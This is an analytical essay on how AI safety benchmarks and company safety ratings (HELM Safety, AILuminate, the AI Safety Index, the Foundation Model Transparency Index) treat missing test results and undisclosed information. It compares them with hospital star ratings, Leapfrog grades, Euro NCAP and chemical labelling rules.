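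The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores below, which are from version 1.16.0. The nonprofit uses this document as one input to its grades for AI companies. The last column is the mean of the other four scores. HarmBench measures how well a model resists harmful requests.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of all five | Average without HarmBench |
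|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

HarmBench accounts for nearly all the difference between these models' averages. Without it, the averages would be within about 0.04 of each other. Grok-4 scores 0.40 on HarmBench but still has a respectable-sounding average of 0.84.

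The other four benchmarks are too easy to separate current models. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue entry based on 81 models from HELM Safety version 1.17.0, lists one of them as saturated, meaning that scores are bunched near the maximum. A saturated test adds almost the same amount to every model's average, which has nearly the same effect as filling in a near-perfect score for a test that was never run.

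Two models in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, have no average because Stanford had not evaluated them. The six models with an average each have all five scores, so the comparison doesn't show how a model with only four would be treated. If Stanford averaged the remaining four, a missing HarmBench score would raise Grok-4's average from 0.84 to 0.95, putting it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average would still include HarmBench.

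Missing scores for whole models may soon be the more common gap. According to *HELM Benchmark*, a third-party page on systems-analysis.ru, HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 and has no new evaluations planned for its official leaderboards. If that is right, a buyer who relies on HELM Safety will find no average for models released since then and may be tempted to use the score of an older model from the same company.

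AIR 2024, also known as AIR-Bench, has a far longer list, with 5,694 prompts for 314 detailed categories, or about 18 per category. A named hazard is therefore much less likely to go untested, but each one is tested with few prompts. A model that passed 18 independent prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 15%. Leaving out a category, even one as serious as biological weapons, would also barely change an average over all the prompts, since 18 prompts can move it by at most 0.3 percentage points.

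### The case for a limited test

MLCommons has never presented AILuminate as a complete test. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, called version 1.0 a beginning and defended grades that non-experts can use. Ghosh and colleagues write that the results apply only to specific hazards and uses, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

A limited test is useful because developers learn what they have to improve and buyers can compare systems that answered the same prompts. A test that covered every hazard would never be finished. Vidgen and colleagues also argued that the hazards in version 0.5 set a minimum standard for almost any chatbot, since there are hardly any uses in which a chatbot should justify violence or help someone find child abuse material. A buyer can reasonably reject a system that fails such a test without knowing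 how it handles other hazards.

This defence depends on the grade being reported with its scope. MLCommons states beside the English results that a good grade means a risk as low as the reference's or lower "within the tested scope", not that the system is risk free. But Ghosh and colleagues' own checklist of ways the benchmark could mislead people includes a task too broad for the prompts to cover properly. One remedy on the checklist is to state prominently that the benchmark has low coverage, and they record that they had not adopted it.

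The defence also fits the version 0.5 lowest-grade rule better than the current pooled rule, because only under the pooled rule can further tests improve a bad overall grade. If the reference rate is 1% in every category, a system with a pooled rate of 3% over twelve categories is Poor. Adding a thirteenth category in which it has no violations lowers the pooled rate to 2.8%, which is Fair, although the system still gives every harmful answer it gave before.

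## Grading AI companies that do not disclose

An outside grader with enough money can often run a test that is missing from a chatbot benchmark. Grading a company is harder because, when a test result is missing, usually only the company knows whether it skipped the test or withheld the result. Hospital raters face a similar problem when a hospital declines their survey.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades companies whether or not they disclose, using public documents and a company survey. Letter grades convert to points, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to zero for an F. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. Four did not respond to the survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names them.

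| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered took the top five places, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. The same thing happened in the Winter 2025 edition, when xAI answered and Meta did not. Meta then started answering and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. Answering may raise a company's grades, or companies with better safety practices may be more willing to answer. Both are probably true to some extent, but the published results aren't enough to separate the two effects.

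### From evidence to a letter grade

The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* describes the method in the most detail. The institute first chooses indicators, 35 in this edition, in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. An indicator may be a benchmark result, an internal practice such as protecting whistleblowers, or a public act such as signing the EU's Code of Practice.

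Staff then fill in an evidence sheet for each indicator, with a column for each company. They draw on technical documents, policies, research papers and journalism. On biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's column lists each test along with its set-up and metrics. In Meta's column, staff note that the company mentions having tested for weapons risks but doesn't disclose the methods or scope of those tests. DeepSeek's column contains only "Not Mentioned".

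The survey is meant to fill some of these gaps. Its 34 questions focus on subjects companies publish little about, and 16 are about whistleblowing. Google DeepMind, for example, had no public whistleblowing policy, but its detailed answers earned it the highest assessment for the quality of its governance arrangements. Taking part also helps a company directly, because survey engagement is one of the ten indicators under information sharing.

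The experts read the sheets and survey answers and give each company a letter grade in each domain they agreed to judge. They grade against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades within each domain if at least three experts submitted one, then averages the six domains with equal weight. The ten indicators on information sharing therefore count as much in total as the four on existential safety.

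Judging by the published scores, the institute rounds down when it converts numbers to letters. OpenAI went from a C+ in Winter 2025 to a C in Summer 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.

The procedure was essentially the same in Summer 2026. The institute added Mistral and two indicators on current harms, which brought the number of indicators to 37. Two of the eight experts left and one joined, so the panel had seven members.

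### How the Index treats silence

The institute treats missing information differently depending on how many companies don't disclose it. If hardly any company discloses something, the institute leaves it out of the grades. For instance, it doesn't grade spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely publish this information.

In Winter 2025, the institute also removed two indicators of robustness, meaning how well safeguards withstand attack. It replaced them with benchmarks that the Center for AI Safety ran on the latest models, including tests of resistance to jailbreaks. The removed indicators came from one-off tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute and the technology company Cisco, and there was no protocol for repeating those tests on newer models. Dropping them was reasonable, since the old results would have described models that the companies had already replaced.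 But no company lost marks for the missing tests, and the overall grade doesn't show that they were removed.

If only some companies do not disclose, the indicator stays and those companies usually get lower grades. The institute writes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published safety framework and "therefore received failing marks" in that domain. But DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each scored 0.55, and Z.ai scored 0.88, which is a D-, so the experts did not apply the worst-score rule strictly. Z.ai may have benefited from a framework it kept private. The institute advised the other two to "establish and publish" one but advised Z.ai only to "publicize" its full framework.

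The penalty for not disclosing also varies. The sheets on dangerous capabilities cover four areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment. DeepSeek is marked "Not Mentioned" in all four, while xAI described tests in three. Yet xAI scored only 1.18 for risk assessment, compared with 1.00 for DeepSeek. The experts may have thought little of xAI's tests, or the domain's other indicators may have narrowed the difference. By Summer 2026, DeepSeek's grade for risk assessment had dropped from a D to an F.

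Missing benchmark results leave similar room for judgement. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still received a grade for current harms in Winter 2025, even though their models had no HELM Safety score. Each expert had to decide, perhaps without noticing, whether to ignore the missing score or lower the grade because of it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out what the experts assumed. Its grading rules require a minimum number of experts for each domain but no minimum amount of evidence.

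The institute treats missing information about human uplift trials as evidence that none took place. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something dangerous. The evidence sheet has "Not Mentioned" for all eight companies, but the results section states that no company has conducted such trials. Elsewhere in the same report, the institute criticises Anthropic for having no uplift trial in its latest round of assessment, which implies that Anthropic had run one before. The statement in the results section may refer only to the models being graded, but even then the evidence shows only that no company reported a trial.

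The institute admits that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from "poor strategy and implementation", because companies control what they disclose. It also can't verify those disclosures and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Grades can therefore be too low for a careful but secretive company and too high for a careless one with impressive documents.

### Leaving out a weak domain

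Anthropic's grades from Summer 2026 show how much one domain can matter.

| Domain | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

These values average 2.55. The published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores, and each letter's value is at or below the score it came from. Without existential safety, the average of the five remaining values is 2.8, which is a B- instead of a C+.

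The increase of 0.25 matches the earlier formula for withholding a category, since (2.8 − 1.3)/6 = 0.25. A D+ covers scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so the published total of about 15.96 leaves between roughly 14.3 and 14.7 for the other five domains. Their average is therefore between about 2.85 and 2.94, which is a B- regardless of rounding.

So Anthropic could gain a grade without improving anything or hiding a result. The institute notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential risk strategy, so a grader who copied the list of domains from one of them might leave it out.

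The companies' ranking would not reveal that a domain was missing either. The Winter 2025 report gives unrounded scores for every domain. Removing existential safety, the weakest domain, raises all eight companies' overall scores, Anthropic's from 2.67 to 2.96, but leaves their order unchanged.

The order changes if a grader removes the existential safety domain for one company alone. DeepSeek scored 0.00 in that domain that winter and came seventh overall with 1.02. A grader could argue that the domain was unmeasured because DeepSeek had no public documents about its strategy. Rescaling over the other five domains would give DeepSeek 1.22 and move it up to fourth, ahead of xAI, Z.ai and Meta. If the domain could take any value from 0 to 4.3, DeepSeek's overall score would be between 1.02 and 1.73, or between a D and a C-. A high score is hard to believe for a company that has published no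 plan. Still, only 0.15 points separated fourth place from seventh, so the rule for scoring one undisclosed domain mattered more than all the measured differences among those four companies.

### Ratings that measure disclosure

Nondisclosure is much easier to grade when the grade measures disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a company one point or none on each of 100 questions about its disclosures, and the total is the company's score. An undisclosed item gets zero, which is an accurate measurement because a company that publishes nothing about its risk evaluations is opaque about them. Giving the same zero in a safety grade would mean guessing whether the evaluations took place.

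Wan and colleagues also give credit for some missing information if the developer explains why it is missing. If a developer trained its model on rented computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can still earn the point by saying so and naming the company that does know. A developer whose contract forbids disclosure also generally earns the point if it is clear about the obligation.

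For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers contacted 23 developers, but only seven submitted reports. The researchers collected public information on six others, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, because they considered these companies too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score, so they avoided the kind of low score given to xAI, which also refused to take part and tied for last place with 14 points out of 100.

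The scoring process produced some direct evidence that what a company discloses is a poor guide to what it does. Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their draft scores and invited corrections. The average score then rose by 9.7 points, and that of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose by 19. Nearly all the changes came from companies' clarifications and new disclosures. The companies are unlikely to have changed many practices in those few weeks, so a good number of the original zeros must have concerned things they already did or knew.

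A company's transparency score doesn't establish whether the company is safe. OpenAI and DeepSeek scored 35 and 32 for transparency, but OpenAI's score in the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index was more than twice DeepSeek's. This is partly because many of the transparency questions are about training data, computing and customers. On the five questions about risk, OpenAI got three points and DeepSeek got one.

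The nonprofit SaferAI also rates what companies publish, but only their safety frameworks, which set out how a company will identify and manage dangers. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four headings (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) as the indicators for its safety frameworks domain, though its own panel does the grading. Such a rating has firmer evidence than most, since anyone can read the document, but it is narrower because a framework describes what a company intends to do.

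*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not grading agents or combining its findings into an overall score. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, or 1,350 fields in total. The researchers write "None found" when they found no public information, "None" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist, and "Not applicable" when the question doesn't fit the agent.

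The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 198 of the 1,350 fields had no public information. The paper's figure is 227, probably because the two counts come from different versions of the data. The gaps are concentrated in the fields about safety, where Staufer and colleagues found nothing for 135 out of 240, or 56%. An average over all 1,350 fields would still look reassuring, because most of them are filled.

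Counting filled fields would be a bad way to grade these agents. One of the eight safety fields is for known security incidents, so a documented incident would raise an agent's total. Manus has information in only one of the eight fields, presumably this one, since it is among the agents with a known incident or reported security concern.

### Whether silence should count against a company

The main argument for penalising companies that do not disclose is that usually only they can provide the missing information, and a penalty removes the incentive to withhold bad results. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey had attracted little interest at first but was already influencing discussions inside companies.

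According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, even though the index scored silence as zero in both years. Mistral stopped submitting reports and lost 37 points, though some of that drop was probably due to harder questions. Some companies evidently prefer a bad score to disclosure. One reason, Wan and colleagues suggest, is that reporting a model's risks could expose a developer to lawsuits. A company might therefore keep quiet on its lawyers' advice even if its safety work is good.

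Answering questions candidly can also lower a company's grade. In Winter 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged that their outside evaluators face restrictions on what they can publish before a model's release. Google DeepMind added that it pays its evaluators. The Future of Life Institute then criticised these arrangements and told Google DeepMind to ensure that its evaluators were not "selectively chosen and compensated". DeepSeek, which had not answered the survey, received no such criticism. A penalty for silence encourages disclosure only if it exceeds the penalty for what the company would have to admit.

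Another objection is that companies disclose in different ways. American developers tend to make voluntary public commitments, whereas Chinese developers deal with regulators through binding rules, official filings and draft standards. In Winter 2025 the institute began giving its experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. The summary is background reading, and the experts decide how to use it because there is no formula for adjusting grades.

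The summaries helped most where the law is specific. A binding national standard requires visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content, and the experts commended Chinese companies for complying with it. The experts had less information on dangerous capabilities, because China had no binding national rules on the most extreme risks. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk applications, but that rule didn't apply to the models from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai.

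A legal duty is some evidence that a company does something, but it is weaker evidence than a published result, and it doesn't distinguish between companies under the same law. In its recommendations for all three Chinese companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" and not the company's own leadership on safety. All three companies still scored lower than in the previous edition. Wan and colleagues, a US-based team, acknowledge a similar weakness in the Transparency Index. Some of their questions may assume Western institutions, and Chinese companies may have other ways of working with their government on oversight.

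Mistral, the French developer that came last in Summer 2026, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. Its models are open-weight, so customers can download and modify them, and Mistral argues that customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about who should provide some of the safeguards. Outsiders can also test a downloadable model, so it matters less if the developer doesn't publish benchmark results.

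But open weights don't show whether a developer tested for dangerous capabilities before release, or what it would do if it found them. Open-weight developers can disclose this if they choose to. IBM, whose flagship model is open-weight, got 95 points in the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, while Alibaba got 26 with an open-weight model. The Mistral model in that comparison, Mistral Medium 3, wasn't open-weight.

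Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share those concerns. This doesn't make their grades wrong, but it matters more when evidence is missing. An expert who already believes that companies are reckless is more likely to read "Not Mentioned" as "not done", and no written rule in the Index stops another expert from reading it more generously. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributes the gap between the leading companies and the rest partly to "limited disclosure". A low grade in the Index is therefore good evidence that a company has disclosed little, but weaker evidence about what it does in private.

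## How hospital, car, chemical and species ratings handle missing data

Hospitals, cars, chemicals and wild species have had widely used ratings for years, and the people who run these ratings have tried most of the rules for missing scores described earlier. The best evidence on who gains from such rules comes from American hospitals, because the US government publishes the data behind its hospital ratings.

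### Stars for American hospitals

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, gives hospitals one to five stars. The regulation, eCFR's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating*, sorts the measures into five groups and gives each a weight. CMS converts each measure to a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a hospital is better or worse than the national average. It averages the Z-scores in each group, standardises the group scores in the same way, and takes their weighted average.

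When a hospital treats too few patients to have results in a group of measures, CMS rescales the other groups' weights, spreading the missing group's weight over them in proportion. If the safety group is missing, the remaining weights add up to 78%, so CMS divides each of them by 0.78.

| Group | Standard weight | Weight if safety is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | 28.2% |
| Safety of care | 22% | none |
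| Readmission | 22% | 28.2% |
| Patient experience | 22% | 28.2% |
| Timely and effective care | 12% | 15.4% |

Suppose a hospital is 0.5 standard deviations better than average in four groups and 1.5 standard deviations worse in safety. Its overall score is 0.78 × 0.5 − 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.06, which is about average. If the same hospital had too few cases to report on safety, its score would be 0.5.

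A hospital may also have only some of the measures in a group. The safety group has eight measures, six of them about infections. If a hospital has all eight, each carries 2.75% of the total weight. CMS redistributes a group's weight when a hospital has none of its measures, so if a hospital has only one infection measure in the safety group, that measure apparently carries the full 22%.

CMS also rates a hospital only if it has at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. In 2026, 3,203 of 4,569 hospitals qualified, according to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026). Small changes to the list of measures can affect how many qualify. When CMS added one measure of hospital-wide deaths, 89 hospitals got a rating that they would not otherwise have had.

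The condition about mortality or safety is worth copying, because a rule that only counts categories can let an AI system receive an overall grade without any results on catastrophic harms.

### Who gained from missing measures

Early studies found that hospitals that reported fewer measures tended to get more stars. *Associations between hospital characteristics, measure reporting, and the Centers for Medicare...* (DeLancey, Softcheck and Chung, 2017) found that high ratings went more often to specialty hospitals and to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Neither has to report everything a general hospital does.

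SullivanCotter's *CMS Star Ratings Disproportionately Benefit Specialty Hospitals Data Show* (2018) found that rated specialty hospitals reported an average of 27 of the 57 measures then in use, while major teaching hospitals reported 51. CMS had not counted mortality in the ratings of 71% of the five-star specialty hospitals.

*The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) leaves open whether hospitals that reported less got better star ratings because they were really better or because the averaging favoured them. It also points out that a specialty hospital may lack a measure because it doesn't offer the treatment, so the measure is inapplicable rather than missing. A study of 3,692 hospitals, reported by Healthcare Dive, found that hospitals with the least to report did better than those in the middle, but those with the most to report were more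 likely than the middle group to get either very low or very high ratings.

CMS responded in 2021 by sorting hospitals into peer groups, based on how many of the five measure groups they have at least three measures in. It now awards stars within each peer group, using an algorithm that clusters hospitals with similar scores into five groups. Gettel, Bagshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Calculation of Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With and Without...*, calculated the 2023 ratings with and without peer groups. Their counts give these shares of five-star hospitals.

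| Groups with at least three measures | Hospitals | Five stars if CMS compares all hospitals together | Five stars with peer groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 194 | 16% | 11% |
| Four | 462 | 23% | 21% |
| Five | 2,420 | 7% | 15% |

When all hospitals were rated together, those missing results in one measure group were about three times as likely to get five stars as hospitals with full results. Peer grouping changed the ratings of 585 hospitals, always by one star. All 493 changes among hospitals with full results were upward, and all 48 among hospitals with results in four groups were downward.

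By 2026 the gap had gone, and 11% of hospitals with four groups and 13% of those with five groups got five stars. But Gettel and colleagues, several of whom run the star ratings for CMS, did not test whether either version was more accurate. Peer grouping makes the share of high ratings similar across peer groups whether or not their hospitals are equally good. Within a peer group, two hospitals without safety results will still get the same stars if their other scores match, even if one is much more dangerous.

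CMS does not publish the peer groups, so patients can't tell whether a hospital's five stars are based on three measure groups or five. In a January 2026 presentation, CMS explained that its patient advisers thought a second label would confuse people.

An AI grader could copy peer grouping, but there are far fewer AI systems than hospitals, so some peer groups would contain only one or two systems. A hospital's peer group also depends on how many groups of measures have enough results, not on which ones. Under the same rule, a chatbot with no test for hate speech would be in the same peer group as one with no test for biological weapons.

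The bigger difference is how much choice those being rated have over what gets reported. CMS tells hospitals that they generally can't pick which measures to report, since the gaps mostly come from low patient numbers. This makes it harder to improve a rating by hiding a bad result. Critical access hospitals are an exception. They join voluntarily, see their rating during a preview of at least 30 days, and can then ask CMS not to publish it. About 410 of the hospitals rated in 2026 were critical access hospitals. If those with poor ratings withhold them more often, the published ratings for small rural hospitals will look better than they should. AI developers can mostly withhold poor results too, and they have even more freedom because they usually decide which tests to run.

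### A safety cap that depends on having safety results

Averaging let some hospitals get five stars despite poor safety scores. In 2026 CMS therefore capped hospitals at four stars if their safety score was in the lowest quarter. From 2027 it will instead take a star away from every hospital in that quarter, except those with only one.

Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures. That is statistically reasonable, since one or two measures may be misleading. But CMS's counts imply that 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals, or 26%, have fewer than three, so the cap can't affect them however bad their safety is. The cap lowered the ratings of only 15 hospitals in 2026.

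Some five-star hospitals have too few safety measures for the cap to apply. Of the 749 hospitals in the peer group with four measure groups, 86 got five stars, but only 48 of the 749 had three or more safety measures. Even if all 48 got five stars, the cap could not apply to at least 38 five-star hospitals.

Under the 2027 rule, if two equally dangerous hospitals would otherwise get four stars, one with three poor safety results would drop to three stars, while one with only two results, both poor, would keep four. Few hospitals are likely to exploit this, since they can't easily choose to report less. A developer that decides which tests to publish could exploit the same rule by publishing only two results. A rule that caps the grades of systems with weak results on dangerous capabilities would therefore also need to cap the grades of systems with too few results.

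### Leapfrog and the hospitals that declined

The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit, grades hospitals from A to F on patient safety twice a year. It uses federal data and its own voluntary survey, which some hospitals don't answer. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem with companies. Healthcare Brew reports that Leapfrog used to replace missing answers with outside data or, if there were none, with the average of similar hospitals. In autumn 2024 it began to base missing scores on the lowest score among participating hospitals.

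Suppose a hospital scores 80 out of 100 on federal data, which make up half of its grade, and declines the survey that makes up the other half. Similar hospitals average 80 on the survey, and the worst participant scores 30. The hospital gets 80 under the old rule and 55 under the new one, a drop from a B to an F on the letter scale used for the invented AI system. The strict worst-score rule would give it 40.

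Giving hospitals that don't take part the lowest real score instead of zero weakens the incentive to take part. If the lowest score on a measure is 30, the hospital that received it could withdraw and get the next-lowest score, perhaps 40. The hospital that scored 40 would then be at the bottom and could do the same. In practice, a hospital that declines the whole survey gets the lowest score on many measures, so it could gain only if it was near the bottom on almost all of them.

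Five Florida hospitals with D and F grades, all in Tenet Healthcare's Palm Beach Health Network, sued Leapfrog in April 2025. On 6 March 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals, finding that Leapfrog's grading method violated Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. He wrote that the method had "no scientific basis" and misrepresented hospital safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026). He ordered Leapfrog to remove the five hospitals' grades and notify users about some past ratings.

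Leah Binder, Leapfrog's president, answered that Leapfrog publishes every element of its method. In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder on the Tenet Healthcare Lawsuit Decision*, she argues that if such openness counts as deceptive, courts could interfere with any rating. She has a point about the threat to other raters, but publishing a rule doesn't make its results accurate. A patient who sees an F has no reason to suspect that part of the grade came from another hospital's score.

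The judge's criticism is strongest if the grade is an estimate of safety. Declining a survey may be some evidence of poor safety, but it hardly shows that a hospital is as bad as the worst participant on every question. The rule is easier to defend as a way to encourage participation, though 450 hospitals still took no part in the 2024 or 2025 survey.

The order covered only five hospitals, but Leapfrog stopped grading all 450. Leapfrog doesn't make changes for individual hospitals because the programme is national, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). The 450 now appear as "Grade Not Assigned", and the journalist Paige Twenter reports that each also carries a red "Declined to Respond" notice. Leapfrog Group's *Frequently Asked Questions About The Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade* (2026) describes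 a separate label, "Not Graded", for hospitals without enough data. The two labels help readers distinguish refusal from a lack of data, though their names are easy to confuse.

Leaving out the 450 hospitals made hospital safety nationwide look much better. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores since removal of non-participating hospitals* reports that D grades fell from 224 to 55 and F grades from 22 to 5. Some hospitals may have improved, and Leapfrog reported progress on several measures. But a reader who compared the two sets of grades without knowing about the lawsuit would conclude that most of the country's worst hospitals had fixed their safety problems within six months.

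In June 2026, WUSF reported that a federal judge had denied Leapfrog's appeal (*Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*, 2026). Appeals from a federal trial court normally go to a panel of judges, so this may have been a request to the trial court, with the main appeal still to come.

The ruling is a warning to AI graders more than a precedent, because it rests on one state's consumer law and on a method that filled in low scores automatically. The AI Safety Index also gives low grades to companies that disclose little, but its experts judge each company's public record. Giving every untested chatbot the worst score and calling the result a safety grade would be closer to what Leapfrog did.

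### Cars and the weakest stage

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe, has a 2026 scheme that scores cars out of 100 in each of four stages, from driving before a crash to rescue afterwards. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that every star level requires a minimum score in each stage and that the stage with the worst result decides the final rating, so a good result in one stage can't make up for a bad one in another.

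Suppose, using invented thresholds, that five stars require at least 70 points in every stage, four require 60 and three require 50. A car that scores 90, 85, 80 and 55 gets three stars, although its average of 77.5 would be enough for five.

Euro NCAP also sets limits within a stage, which it calls backstops. In the crash protection stage, a car that scores zero for the head, neck, chest or abdomen can't get five stars, however many points it earns elsewhere. An AI grader could set a similar limit within a broad category. For example, a system that helped with every request about nerve agents could be ineligible for an A even if it refused every other request about weapons.

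Version 0.5 of MLCommons's benchmark also based the overall grade on the worst result, but it ignored categories without a test. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment* (2026) requires a car to reach the necessary score in each stage, so a car that skips a stage can't get a star. Grading by the worst result is much safer when all the tests are compulsory.

A car can also miss points because it lacks a feature. In the post-crash safety stage, 20 of the 100 points are for an advanced emergency call system and 5 are for a brake that helps prevent a second collision, so a car with neither can get at most 75. These zeros are measurements, because the inspector knows that the equipment isn't there, whereas a zero for an AI system that nobody tested isn't based on any measurement.

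Car ratings also expire. According to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, a rating normally lasts six or seven years, and Euro NCAP revises its tests every few years, usually making them harder. The old crash results still hold for the old car, but a car that earned five stars under an old scheme might not earn them now. Expiry also keeps new hazards from going unnoticed, because a model tested before a hazard was added to the tests eventually loses its rating.

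Six years would be much too long for an AI rating to last, because developers replace models within months and can change a model's instructions overnight, and attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. The rating would also have to end early if the developer changed the system. Car ratings have a mild form of this problem, because one tested car has to represent a range of versions. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating* has sections on these variants and on how long ratings last.

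A car that Euro NCAP has never tested has no star rating. A tested car can also end up with no stars if it performs too poorly to reach the minimum score for one star, so a buyer who sees no stars needs to know whether the car was tested.

### Chemicals and the unknown percentage

The United Nations has a common system for classifying and labelling chemicals, which the European Union and the United States have written into law. The system covers missing data on acute toxicity, which is how poisonous a single dose or short exposure is. Mixtures such as cleaning products often contain an ingredient that nobody has tested for acute toxicity.

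REACHonline's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic* sets out the EU's rules for mixtures with ingredients that lack usable acute toxicity data. A company classifies the mixture from its known ingredients. If an ingredient without usable data makes up at least 1% of the mixture, the label must also give the percentage of the mixture whose acute toxicity is unknown, so readers can see how much of the product the hazard class doesn't cover.

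The calculation uses an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) for each ingredient, which for swallowed chemicals is roughly the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that would kill half of the test animals. A lower number means a stronger poison. If *C*ᵢ is the percentage of ingredient *i* in the mixture, the standard formula is

100 / ATE(mixture) = Σ *C*ᵢ / ATEᵢ,

where the sum covers the known toxic ingredients. Harmless ones such as water add nothing to it. When ingredients of unknown toxicity make up more than 10% of the mixture, the company has to replace the 100 with 100 − *U*, where *U* is their total percentage:

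(100 − *U*) / ATE(mixture) = Σ *C*ᵢ / ATEᵢ.

The adjusted formula is rescaling. Dividing both sides by 100 − *U* gives

1 / ATE(mixture) = Σ [*C*ᵢ / (100 − *U*)] × (1 / ATEᵢ).

1/ATE measures how toxic an ingredient is, and the new weights of all the known ingredients, including the harmless ones, add up to one. The formula therefore gives the mixture the average toxicity of its known part, just as the invented AI system got 90 from its three tested categories. This is right only if the unknown part is, on average, as toxic as the known part.

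If unknown ingredients make up 10% or less of the mixture, the company uses the standard formula unchanged. Those ingredients add nothing to the sum, so the calculation treats them as harmless, like water. The equivalent for an AI grade would be to give an untested category a perfect score as long as its weight was small.

A mixture might contain 12% of a solvent with an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) of 300, 58% water and 30% of an untested ingredient. The solvent contributes 12/300 = 0.04 to the sum used to calculate the mixture's ATE. The EU's categories for swallowed chemicals run from 1, the most poisonous, to 4, which has an upper limit of 2,000.

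| Assumption about the untested 30% | ATE of the mixture | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2,500 | None |
| Same average as the known part (adjusted formula) | 1,750 | 4 |
| ATE of 50 | 156 | 3 |
| ATE of 1 | 3.3 | 1 |

The adjusted formula is more cautious than treating the ingredient as harmless, and in this example it changes the result from no category to category 4. It can still be badly wrong, because the mixture could belong in category 1 if the untested ingredient were a strong poison. ATE values also have no minimum above zero, so a company can't calculate a firm worst case the way an AI grader can with scores from 0 to 100.

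The warning on the label is more useful than the adjustment because it stays true whatever the ingredient turns out to be. However, it gives the untested share by mass, which can be very different from that share of the danger. In the last row of the table, the untested 30% accounts for 99.9% of the mixture's toxicity. Saying that 8% of an AI grade rests on no tests could mislead in the same way if that 8% was biological weapons. Chemists agree on how to weigh an ingredient, but the untested share of a list of AI hazards depends on how the grader divided and weighted the list.

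Testing a chemical mixture as a whole avoids the problem of missing data on its ingredients. For most hazards, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives such tests priority over calculations from ingredients. ChemSafetyPro's *When to Label Ingredients of Unknown Acute Toxicity under GHS and How* notes that the United States requires the warning about unknown ingredients only when the mixture has not been classified by testing it as a whole. The equivalent for AI is to test the finished product rather than infer its safety from tests of the underlying model.

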